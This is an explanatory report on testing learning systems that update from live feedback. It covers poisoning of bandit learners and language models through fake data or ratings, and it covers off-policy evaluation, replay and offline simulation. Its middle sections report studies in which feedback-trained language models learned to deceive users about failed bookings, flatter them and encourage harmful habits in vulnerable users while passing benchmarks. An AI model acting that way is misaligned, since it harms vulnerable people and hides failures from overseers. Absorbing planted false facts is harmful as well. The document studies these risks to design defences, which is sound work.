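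The proof covers two standard learners. One explores at random but less often over time, and the other favours options with a high average reward or few trials. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best single option shrinks to zero.

Many attackers who cannot alter genuine rewards can still create fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add records, each with a rating in the normal range. The attack still works with fake records making up a share of the total that shrinks toward zero, as long as the lowest permitted rating is far enough below the target's true average.

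The headline site is a small-scale example of this effect. Suppose headline B has had 1,000 showings and 60 clicks, while A's measured click rate is 5%. An attacker adds 1,000 fake visits to B with no clicks, which halves B's measured rate from 6% to 3%. B now needs another 4,000 real showings to catch up with A. With 10% exploration, that takes 40,000 visitors, and the site loses about 360 clicks in the meantime.

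The site does recover, because it never stops exploring. Learners that explore less as they gain confidence recover much more slowly. For one common type, Zeng and colleagues show that a sufficiently suppressed option can stay untried for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records about it. Permanent exploration therefore gives some protection against both poisoning and bad luck, though a persistent attacker can keep adding records.

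Language models are harder to steer, but users can do it with ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and upvotes the statement when it appears. The researchers trained a small open model on 200 such ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. In multiple-choice questions, the model then chose a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly differed, so a check based on standard benchmarks would have missed the change.

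The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate, compared with 34% without poisoning.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts mostly disappeared at normal doses of poisoned ratings, and even 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. An insecure coding habit was easier to implant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions, perhaps because the model could already produce the pattern and training only had to make it more likely. The experiment used small models and no company's filters, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how well it would work on a commercial chatbot.

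### When the agent works on the people who rate it

A learner can go wrong even if every user is sincere. If it is rewarded when people approve, it can earn that reward by improving its answers, by finding people who approve of bad answers, or by changing what people want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

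They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training. In each round it held conversations with simulated users, a second language model rated them as the user might, and the researchers trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off. There were four settings, with about 128,000 different openings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
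- **Booking help.** The booking tool failed, and users could not see the error. The model learned to claim success or to talk people out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users open to this kind of influence. The model learned to recognize those users from background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else reasonable advice.

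A hypothetical example shows why training would find such a strategy. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 20% of them and 60% of other users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of them and 20% of other users. Honest advice for everyone earns 59.2% approval overall, and encouragement for everyone earns 21.4%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else honest advice earns 60.6%. An A/B test would record a gain of 1.4 percentage points over honest advice for everyone, but it would not reveal that the vulnerable users had stopped getting honest advice.

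The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even at up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on safety benchmarks but made little difference to the therapy results. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

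The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that change people over time. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over ten turns was too unstable to show much. In the therapy and politics settings, the model exploited wishes and opinions that users already had. It influenced what users did next only in the advice and booking settings. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because it assumes users who take the harmful action have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly.

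### What later work confirmed and limited

The simulation assumes that some real people reward answers that are bad for them, and there is now evidence that they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs or in which someone handed over personal judgements and decisions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems got more thumbs-ups than the baseline. The study measured potential for harm and mostly could not observe what people did afterwards, but rewarding a learner with thumbs-ups would push it towards such exchanges.

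Predicting ratings more accurately would not remove this problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mostly theoretical analysis, finds that preference training can amplify sycophancy even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

Whether a model learns to exploit people is harder to predict than the 2024 results suggested. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of different sizes in three of the same settings, adapted so that half the users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and politics settings (+0.81 and +0.72). Most safety benchmarks did not predict exploitation, although a sycophancy benchmark predicted it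 well in the advice setting.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that their training method gave some protection. They trained each model by comparing five of its own replies to the same prompt, so a model that almost never produced a harmful reply had little chance to learn from one. Williams and colleagues had picked the 10 best and 10 worst conversations from 160 different prompts, which lets a rare harmful reply into the training data if it gets a high rating. This is mildly encouraging for live learners that use on-policy data, but many models in the Eshuijs study still learned to exploit users. That study also used simulated users and did not retest the 2% result.

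The closest test on real people is Meta's experiment with hearts. Han and colleagues noticed a more cheerful tone and too many goodbyes, and reported no manipulation. But they relied on averages and on reading samples, which could easily miss manipulation aimed at a small minority of users. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations, where I expect vulnerable users to be easiest to find.

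### Which defences would have caught each incident

MIT Technology Review listed several fixes that people had proposed for Tay, and OpenAI described its own for the GPT-4o update. Most would have helped with only one of the two incidents.

| Defence | Tay | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the repeat function | Yes for many of the worst tweets, no for the Gervais reply | Irrelevant |
| Block offensive words | Yes for tweets that named Hitler, no for "It was made up" | No, flattery uses ordinary words |
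| Limit each user's influence | Little help against a coordinated group | No, the bias was in ordinary ratings |
| Keep newly learned text out of public posts | Yes, if the text came from users | Irrelevant |
| Have people approve the output or release | Yes, but Tay posted more than once a second | Probably, if the testers' doubts had been enough to block it |
| Test for sycophancy | Irrelevant | Probably |
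| Run an A/B test on ratings | Unlikely | No, OpenAI ran one and the model passed |

Shutting Tay down and restoring the old GPT-4o limited the damage in both cases, but only after the public had seen the problem.

Defending against poisoning requires limits on how many training examples can come from one account or a group of similar accounts, because the number of bad ratings seems to matter more than their share of the data. It also requires tests for the specific facts and habits an attacker might target, though nobody can list all of these in advance.

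Manipulation of a small group is the hardest to catch. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like the ones used in training, because general benchmarks may never include the cues that trigger the behavior. Even then, their automated judges recognized open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than a gentle suggestion not to book a flight. Rewarding the model for users' long-term wellbeing might be better, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers would have to weigh what people want in the moment, which is all a thumbs-up records, against what they say they want after reflection.

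## Yahoo's news recommender: testing a learner by replaying recorded choices

Microsoft and OpenAI both discovered their chatbots' faults in public. A company would rather use its own records to predict how a new policy or learner will behave. Yahoo's engineers tried this in 2009 and 2010 on the company's front page, one of the most visited pages on the internet. They showed randomly chosen news articles to some visitors, recorded who clicked, and used the records to estimate how well several learners would have chosen articles.

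### What a log leaves out

When a visitor to the headline site sees headline A and doesn't click, the log records that outcome but not whether she would have clicked on B. Every log of live decisions has this gap, which *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) calls the "partial-label" problem.

Comparing average click rates doesn't solve it. If people click more in the evening and the old policy showed A mostly then, A will look better than it is. Engineers usually address this by making some choices at random and recording the probability of each choice. They can then use off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under one policy (the logging policy) to estimate how another, fixed policy would perform.

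### Reweighting the records

The simplest estimate gives each record a weight. If x is the situation, a the recorded action and r the reward, the weight is the probability that the new policy π would take that action, divided by the probability that the logging policy π_b took it:

estimated reward = average of r × π(a|x) / π_b(a|x)

Suppose the headline site showed A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%, chosen at random. Of 1,000 visitors, 900 saw A and 45 of them clicked, while 100 saw B and 6 clicked. The site wants to know what would happen if it showed each headline half the time. Each A record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each B record gets 0.5/0.1, or 5:

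(45 × 0.56 + 6 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.5%

This is halfway between the two click rates, as it should be. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such logs, if the recorded probabilities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. If an editor had always shown A, no weighting could recover B's click rate.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. To estimate the click rate of a policy that always shows B, the site has to give each B record a weight of 10, so one extra click raises the estimate by one percentage point. With a true click rate of 6%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 2.4 points, compared with 0.75 points if the site ran the new policy live for 1,000 visitors. If the logging policy had shown B only 1% of the time, the standard error would be about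 7.7 points.

Engineers have two common ways to reduce this noise. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. The doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction, r̂, and uses the log to correct it:

estimated reward = average of [ r̂(x, π) + (π(a|x) / π_b(a|x)) × (r − r̂(x, a)) ]

Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action, and r̂(x, π) is the average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. Suppose that by chance 120 visitors saw B, rather than the expected 100, and 7 of them clicked. For the policy that always shows B, the plain estimate is 70/1,000, or 7%. The self-normalised estimate is 70/1,200, or 5.8%. If a model fitted to earlier data predicts 5.5% for B, the doubly robust estimate is 5.5% plus a correction of 0.4 points, or 5.9%. Both are closer to the true 6% than the plain estimate, which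 was inflated by the 20 extra showings of B.

The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) explains that the doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are accurate. The researchers tested it on records from a large website that had randomly varied the type of result at the top of its search page. They knew the logging policy's actual average reward, so they could check the estimates for that policy. The model's predictions alone were 21% too high, and plain weighting was within 1%. The doubly robust estimate was 2.6% too low, which the researchers attribute to imperfectly recorded probabilities. In another test, on visits to a web portal, the doubly robust method reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average. The method is a sensible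 default, but it can't make up for poor logging.

Engineers can check in advance whether a log is informative enough by computing its effective sample size, where w is the weight of each record:

n_e = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For the policy that always shows B, the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 100, the number of visitors who saw B. The effective sample can shrink much more when there are more actions. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 20 actions, in which the logging policy takes its top-ranked action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If a new policy chooses that same action only half the time, the effective sample size is 1% of the log.

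They advise exploring among plausible alternatives instead of spreading exploration evenly over every action. They also penalised new policies for moving far from the logging policy, which increased the effective sample size up to fivefold with little effect on average reward. Off-policy evaluation therefore tends to favour small changes, as Meta's engineers also found with their bidder.

### Turning an estimate into a release test

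A release test needs more than a good estimate, since the estimate may be high by luck. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed computing a lower confidence bound, a figure unlikely to exceed the policy's true performance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same researchers, describes a release rule. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance and an error rate δ, and the probability that the program returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

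The headline site could require 95% confidence that always showing B beats A's 5% click rate. Suppose 1,000 records give an estimated click rate of 6% for B, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The lower bound on B's rate is then about 2%, so B fails the test. If the estimate stayed at 6%, B would pass with about 16,000 records.

That calculation assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality gives a stricter bound that assumes only that each weighted reward is between 0 and 10, and it would require about 1.5 million records. Tighter methods exist, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact bounds based on importance weights generally need a lot of data, and proposes approximate bounds without the strict guarantee.

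Testing repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. If a company runs independent tests on 20 policies that are all slightly too poor, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally gave 2δ as the limit on the total error over any number of rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds, up to a maximum of 1.

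A learner that updated every hour would need 168 tests a week. Keeping the week's total error within 5% would require an error rate of 0.03% per test. On the bell-curve calculation, B would then need about 70,000 records to pass, and few sites could collect that many new records every hour. A company could test less often, but it would then be doing batch retraining.

### Why a learner needs a different test

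Off-policy evaluation can score a learner's current policy, but it provides little information about the policies the learner will produce later. In principle, engineers could apply the same weighting to whole histories, by finding stretches of the log in which every choice matched what the learner would have done and weighting each stretch by how unlikely the match was. Dudík and colleagues show why this fails. If the logging policy picks uniformly at random among K actions, a matching stretch of T decisions has a weight of K^T. With two headlines and 20 visitors, only about one stretch in a million would match all of the learner's choices.

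The replay method avoids this by relying on the contextual-bandit assumption that what one visitor sees doesn't affect who arrives next or how they behave. An engineer can therefore assemble a history from scattered records, skipping those that don't match, instead of having to find an unbroken stretch. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) contained a first version of the method. Li and colleagues then worked out its properties and tested it against live traffic.

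### Ten log entries by hand

Suppose the headline site shows A or B at random with equal probability and records ten visits. The learner under test shows whichever headline has the higher click rate so far, and picks A when the rates are tied. It starts by counting each headline as having had one click in two showings.

For each log entry, the engineer checks which headline the learner would show. If it matches the headline in that entry, the learner gets the recorded outcome and updates its click rates. Otherwise, the engineer discards the entry and the learner stays unchanged.

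| Entry | Learner's rates for A and B | Learner picks | Visitor saw | Clicked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A | A | no | keep |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/2 | B | A | yes | discard |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/2 | B | B | no | keep |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3 | A | A | yes | keep |
| 5 | 2/4, 1/3 | A | B | yes | discard |
| 6 | 2/4, 1/3 | A | B | no | discard |
| 7 | 2/4, 1/3 | A | A | no | keep |
| 8 | 2/5, 1/3 | A | B | yes | discard |
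| 9 | 2/5, 1/3 | A | A | no | keep |
| 10 | 2/6, 1/3 | A | B | no | discard |

The learner keeps five entries, one with a click, so its estimated click rate is 20%. The learner must not update on the discarded entries. At entry 5, for example, a live learner would have shown A and never found out that the visitor liked B.

Changing one outcome can change the learner's later choices. If the visitor at entry 3 had clicked, the learner would have shown B for the rest of the log and kept six entries with three clicks, for an estimate of 50%. Ten entries are far too few for a real test, but the example shows why a learner's results can vary much more than a fixed policy's.

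### Why replay is unbiased

For each logged visitor, the learner picks one of K actions based on its history so far. Because the logging policy chose evenly at random, the learner's pick has a 1/K chance of matching the logged action, whichever action it picks, whoever the visitor is, and whether or not she would click. The matching entries, which the replay keeps, are therefore a fair sample of visitors, with the outcomes that the learner's own choices would have produced.

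Since this is true at every step, any given history is exactly as likely in the replay as in live use. Li and colleagues prove this for every learner, as long as visits are independent and their pattern doesn't change over time. The estimated reward is therefore unbiased, and so is anything else an engineer might measure from the history, such as performance in the worst hour or how often the learner's preferred choice changed. That makes replay more useful for safety than a method that estimates only the average reward.

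The drawback is that replay discards most of the log. With K possible actions, a test of T decisions needs K × T entries on average. Van Emden and Kaptein (2018) demonstrate this in *contextual* with a public log of 10,000 entries and ten actions, from which replay keeps about 1,000 entries. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at a time, so a log of 40 million visits would leave about 2 million. A bidder that can bid any number would almost never match the log exactly.

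Replay also works with uneven logging, but it keeps less of the log. If the headline site showed A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%, keeping every match would give too much weight to visitors for whom the learner picks A. The engineer has to discard eight in nine of the A matches at random, which leaves the learner with 10% of the log instead of the half it would get from even logging. Dudík and colleagues developed a version that uses the discarded entries to improve the reward estimate and accepts a small bias to keep more matches.

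An unbiased estimate of a learner's average reward can hide serious failures in individual runs. Li and colleagues give the example of a learner that looks at its first visitor and then commits forever to one of two articles, chosen with equal probability. One article always earns a click and the other never does. The learner's average reward is 0.5, but each run scores either 1 or 0, however long it lasts, so a single replay would make it look perfect or useless. An engineer has to repeat the replay on different data and look at the spread of results. If the learner will run live only once, the bad runs matter more than the average.

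### What the Yahoo test found

Yahoo's front page had a panel that highlighted one article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. For some visitors, Yahoo picked the article at random, which gave Li and colleagues the log they needed.

The researchers first tested replay on a series of choices whose live results were known. For ten days in November 2009, a live system picked the article with the highest estimated click rate, updating its estimates every five minutes. The researchers then scored the same picks on about 40 million visits from the same days in which the article shown was chosen at random. The replayed and live click rates were very close on every day. To get this agreement, they had to count repeated views of one article by the same person as a single view. People may become less likely to click on an article they keep seeing, which would slightly violate the bandit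 assumption.

They then tested three learners, each of which also served some live visitors. One ranked articles by overall click rate. Another kept separate click rates for 18 age and gender groups, and a third predicted each visitor's clicks from personal attributes. Yahoo sometimes forced an article into the panel, and the logs didn't record when, so the replayed and live click rates could not match exactly. Li and colleagues therefore divided the replayed rate by the live rate for each learner on each day. If replay doesn't favor any learner, those ratios should rise and fall together.

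The ratios mostly moved in step. Over 16 days in May 2009, the line relating the ratios for the two simpler learners had a slope of 1.019, where 1 would mean they moved exactly in step. For the simplest learner and the personalised one, the slope was 1.113 over 18 days in 2010. These results are good support for using replay to find large differences between learners, but weaker support for trusting differences of a few percent. Companies often care about even smaller differences, as Meta did with its bidder.

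The comparison also didn't test a loop that matters for live learning, in which a learner's choices determine what it finds out next. The live learners updated their estimates from the random-article traffic, not from the results of their own choices. The proof covers this loop, but only if its assumptions are true.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran three standard learners 100 times each on random halves of a day's data. The replay results were fairly stable, with a standard deviation in click rate between about 1% and 2.4% of the average. The worst run of the least stable learner was 8% below its average. These figures probably understate the real uncertainty, because the samples overlapped and all came from the same day.

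Learning speed is harder to judge from a replay. With 20 articles in the pool, the learner gets only a twentieth of each hour's visits, so it looks slower to learn about a new article than it would be if it served every visitor live.

### Microsoft's support bot

*Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two contextual bandits that Microsoft used in its support bot and tested very differently. One chose which topics to offer after a customer typed a question. The other suggested topics when a customer clicked "Get help" on a Windows settings page, before they had typed anything. The main reward for both was a "yes" when the bot asked whether it had solved the problem.

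For typed questions, a new policy had to pass an off-policy test before an A/B test. The self-normalised estimate of its reward had to be higher than the logging policy's reward and have low variance. For this estimate, the engineers could use only sessions in which the customer answered the survey and the two policies agreed on the topic the customer clicked. The final decision still depended on the A/B test, which also measured things the offline test could not, such as how many people used the bot at all. The first version of this bandit to reach an A/B test raised the share of "yes" answers in the survey by 12.45% over the policy then in use.

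For the settings pages, the learner collected new clicks and survey answers every four hours and updated itself. Microsoft ran an A/B test before giving it all the traffic, but nobody tested the individual updates. An automated monitor raised an alert if something looked unusual. Human editors also chose a list of topics for each page, and the bot showed that list whenever the list's estimated value was higher than that of the learner's suggestions.

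After the launch, Microsoft kept a small share of customers on the editors' lists for comparison. The learner had been released after an initial A/B test showed gains in other measures, but over time its problem-resolution rate fell behind that of the lists. The learner had been multiplying its estimated chance of a click by its estimated chance of a "yes" after a click. The engineers changed the formula to give clicks less weight on pages with enough survey answers. In several weeks of monitoring, the new version resolved 2.36% more problems than the editors' lists and sent 4.09% fewer customers to a human agent.

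This is some of the best evidence for keeping a permanent comparison group alongside a live learner. Without one, the engineers could easily have blamed the fall on a new Windows release or harder questions. The monitoring worked only because the company was willing to let some customers get worse suggestions for a while. That is acceptable for printer problems but wouldn't be in many other settings.

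In a later two-week A/B test, Microsoft let the bandit for typed questions retrain part of its model hourly. Its resolution rate was 1.48% higher than the frozen version's (p = 0.03). This followed the order Karampatziakis and colleagues had recommended, which is to A/B test a single trained policy first and then the whole self-updating loop. They advise training the loop only on its own share of the traffic during the test, because that is the kind of data it will have after launch.

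Their earlier account also shows how easily a log can go wrong. The bot based its random choices on a supposedly unique identifier, so that a customer who repeated a question would get the same answer. The identifier suddenly became blank for a large fraction of the data, so the choices were no longer properly random, and the offline results stopped matching the live ones. The team then added statistical tests to detect such faults. Any safety argument based on off-policy evaluation or replay needs similar checks, since both methods depend on knowing how the logging policy made its choices.

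### Using old A/B tests to decide whether to adapt

Many companies already have randomised logs from ordinary A/B tests. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) used doubly robust estimates on such logs to assess whether a contextual bandit would be worth deploying.

Whether the best bandit policies beat fixed alternatives depended on the data. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, they were not clearly better than sending everyone the same email. In an advertising dataset with 2.5 million records, they clearly beat the fixed alternatives. In a job-training dataset with 614 people, too few comparable people had received each treatment to tell.

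Alves and colleagues warn that their method scores a snapshot of each bandit's policy, while the real bandit would keep changing as it learned. They also tried the policies in a simulator, but it used the same reward probabilities as the training data, so they call this test a best case.

These results are also a weak justification for live learning because the bandit policies could treat different people differently, while the fixed alternatives gave everyone the same treatment or chose at random. A company could get much of the same benefit by training a personalised policy on the old log and freezing it. The method is useful for testing whether personalisation would help, but justifying continued learning after release requires other evidence, such as evidence that people's responses change.

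### When the log misses the situations that matter

Choosing actions at random ensures that the log contains every action, but the log may still lack some situations the new policy would encounter. This matters most when a policy's choices affect later situations, as a pricing simulation by Rawat shows.

A simulated firm offers each arriving customer one of six discounts, from nothing to a quarter off. Customers compare the offer with the average discount so far, so frequent discounts make full price less attractive later. The best of six candidate policies was to offer almost no discounts. Rawat tried to identify it from three kinds of log, each with 500 runs of 40 customers:

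| Log | Best policy's visits at average discounts lower than 99% of those in the random log, or the equivalent for each log | Rank correlation with true values | Reward lost by trusting the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 75% | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| One existing policy with some exploration | 90% | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Seven past policies with some exploration | 0% | 0.70 | 0.04 |

These results are for a method that fits a model of future rewards to the log. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ordered the six policies perfectly, and 0 would mean it did no better than chance. The true values of the best and worst policies differed by 0.34, so losing 0.21 meant giving up more than half of the possible gain.

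The random log contained plenty of full-price offers, but almost all of them went to customers who had come to expect discounts. It had very little information about a market where discounts are rare, which is where the best policy would mostly operate. The mixed log did better because some of the past policies had kept discounts low for a whole run.

Importance weighting didn't solve the problem. The weights multiply over 40 decisions, so for the best policy, the random log's 500 runs had an effective sample size of about 1.5. The exact figures come from a simulation of a single invented market and don't carry over to real ones, but the reason for the failure isn't specific to that market. A learner is especially prone to it because its updates can lead it into situations that no earlier policy created.

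## Offline learner simulation: replay when actions change what comes next

Replay worked for Yahoo's news recommender because one visitor's click didn't affect who arrived next, so engineers could skip any record that didn't match the learner's choice. A shop that sets discounts can't skip records as freely, because after the learner gives a customer a discount, the next record has to come from someone who has just had one.

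Tang and colleagues call the general problem offline learner simulation. Given a log, the task is to produce histories with the same probabilities as if the learner had acted in the real environment. For every possible history h_T of T steps, a perfect simulation would satisfy:

P_sim(h_T) = P_real(h_T)

Off-policy evaluation only has to estimate a fixed policy's average reward, but a simulation of a learner has to get the whole history right because the learner builds its later policies from that history.

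Tang and colleagues judge a simulation by its efficiency, which is the number of steps it runs before the data run out, and its fidelity, which is how closely it matches live learning. They can't easily compare all possible histories, so they track one number as the learner trains, such as the average reward its current policy would earn, and measure the typical gap (the root-mean-square error) between the simulated and real learning curves. They warn that matching curves don't prove that the histories match, and that errors are comparable only over the same number of steps. Measuring fidelity also requires a real run of the learner, so researchers can check the method this way, but a company can't check its own simulation before launch.

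### Drawing outcomes from queues

Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed several simulators for problems where actions affect later situations. Their queue-based evaluator relies on a "state", a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. It works as follows:

1. Sort the log into queues, one for each combination of state and action, and shuffle each queue. Each record contains a reward and the next state.
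2. Put the learner in the starting state and let it choose an action.
3. Take a record from the matching queue, give the learner its reward and next state, and let the learner update its policy.
4. Continue from the new state until the learner needs a record from an empty queue, then stop.

Suppose the shop has only five records:

| Customer expects | Shop offers | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
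| full price | full price | buys, still expects full price; doesn't buy, still expects full price |
| full price | discount | buys, now expects discounts |
| discounts | full price | doesn't buy, still expects discounts |
| discounts | discount | buys, still expects discounts |

The simulated customer starts out expecting full price. The learner offers a discount, so she buys and now expects discounts. The learner then tries full price, and she doesn't buy. If the learner tries full price again, the simulation stops after two steps because the queue is empty, leaving three records unused.

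Since the state contains everything relevant, any record from the right queue can stand in for a live outcome. Mandel and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator supplies a record, the outcome has the same probabilities as it would have live, given the history so far. The method doesn't require knowing how the logging policy chose its actions, which is useful for data such as records of doctors' treatment decisions, where nobody wrote down the probability of each choice.

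The whole simulation should stop at the first empty queue, because starting again with a new customer would give the learner the wrong mix of situations. Suppose half of all customers arrive expecting discounts and the learner always charges them full price, which almost never happened in the log. If the engineers dropped each customer who led to an empty queue, the learner would soon meet almost nobody who expected discounts. Mandel and colleagues give a similar example.

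Stopping causes a subtler bias when engineers average over many runs. If 99% of the logged offers were discounts, runs in which the learner offers discounts will tend to last longer. If discounts also earn more, the average over the remaining runs will overstate the learner's performance. To limit this bias, engineers usually report results only up to a length that most runs reach.

### Accepting or rejecting each record

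The queue-based evaluator chooses an action before it looks for a record, so it can stop in a state that has plenty of records for other actions. Per-state rejection sampling, from the same paper, keeps one queue per state and takes the next record whatever its action. It then accepts that record with probability

π(a|s) / (M × π_b(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy, π_b is the logging policy, a is the recorded action and s is the state. M is the largest value of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) for any action in that state, which keeps the acceptance probability from exceeding 1. If the simulator rejects a record, it discards it and tries the next one in the queue.

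Suppose the learner currently chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the logging policy chose each with probability 0.5. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so M is 1.6. The simulator accepts a record of the first action with probability 1.6/1.6 = 1 and a record of the second with probability 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 records, it would keep all 500 of the first action and about 125 of the second. That is 62.5% of the records, and the first action makes up 80% of those kept, matching the learner's policy.

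The simulation always keeps 1/M of the records. If the learner behaves exactly like the logging policy, every record is kept. If the learner always chooses the same action, half the records are kept when the log covers two actions evenly, and a fifth when it covers five. The simulation therefore uses up data faster as the learner favors one action more strongly.

Mandel and colleagues found little reason to prefer the queue-based evaluator unless the logging policy is unknown. They also proposed accepting or rejecting whole episodes, which removes the need to define states. This works well for short episodes but badly for long ones, because every decision is another chance for the learner's action to differ from the logged one.

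They tested the methods on Treefrog Treasure, a game in which children guide a frog through fractions problems. The log covered 11,550 players, and the learner chose among 11 settings for each problem. With four decisions per player and a learner that randomised a lot, per-state rejection sampling simulated an average of 174 players before it stopped. Whole-episode sampling averaged 261, about 2% of the players in the log. The state included every earlier setting, so there were 1,331 possible sequences of settings before the fourth decision, and many queues must have been very short.

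### Grouping observations into hidden states

The problem is much worse when states almost never repeat. If a dispatcher's state includes a driver's exact GPS position, nearly every record will have its own queue, and the simulation will end within a few steps.

Tang and colleagues consider environments in which each observation comes from one of a limited number of hidden states. For example, thousands of GPS positions might correspond to the state "at the airport". They train an encoder, a neural network that assigns each observation to a category, and then run per-state rejection sampling with one queue per category. The learner still receives the raw observations, so engineers can test it in the form they would deploy.

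The encoder learns from the log alone. The network is trained on real records of an observation, an action and the next observation, along with fakes in which the next observation comes from an unrelated record. It reduces each observation to a category before classifying the record as real or fake, which pushes it to keep the information that determines where an action can lead and ignore the rest.

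A preliminary test used the true hidden states instead of an encoder. It added four random bits to each position in a small grid, giving 16 possible observations per position. With 1,000 logged episodes, the simulated learning curves matched the real ones whether the queues used full observations or only positions. The position-only simulations ran about twice as long.

### The grid-world experiment

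The main experiment used a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left cell and tries to reach the top right. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of -0.1. The agent observes a random point inside its cell rather than the cell's number, so essentially no two observations are the same.

The log contained 1,000,000 steps from a policy that chose evenly among the five actions. The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes a neural-network policy. It could train for up to 50 epochs of 5,000 steps each. The researchers ran each simulation ten times and compared the average learning curve with that of ten real runs.

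They also tested an "oracle" that knew the true cells, and three cruder simulators that ignored the state, the action probabilities or both:

| Simulator | How it supplies records | Median length in epochs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True cell, with rejection sampling | 17 | 0.173 |
| Encoder | Learned category, with rejection sampling | 16 | 0.203 |
| State only | Matching state, whatever the action | 50 | 1.148 |
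| Action only | Any state, with rejection sampling | 50 | 1.221 |
| Random | Any record | 50 | 1.514 |

The shortest route takes eight moves and earns 0.3, so the encoder's error equals about two wasted moves per episode. The cruder simulators had errors equal to 11 to 15 moves. The oracle should be nearly exact, so its error of 0.173 is probably mostly chance variation between runs, and the encoder added little to it. The comparison with the cruder simulators is less exact because they ran about three times as long.

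Even the oracle completed only 85,000 steps from a million records. A learner that had settled on one action in each cell would keep a fifth of the records, enough for 200,000 steps if they were in the cells it visited. But a random walk spends most of its time near the start, while a good learner passes near the goal in every episode, so the queues near the goal probably ran out first.

The encoder used only 20 of its 50 available categories for the 25 cells. One category wrongly combined two neighbouring cells on the right edge, and another combined the starting cell with a cell three squares away. The centre cell was split between two categories. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real grid, some simulated paths matched the real ones closely. Others jumped from the start to the lower right in a single step, which is impossible in the real grid.

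So the learning curve was about right even though some of the paths were wrong. That may be fine for choosing between two learners by their average reward. It is much less acceptable for predicting whether a learner will enter a forbidden area, because the simulator could move the learner past the area or place it inside.

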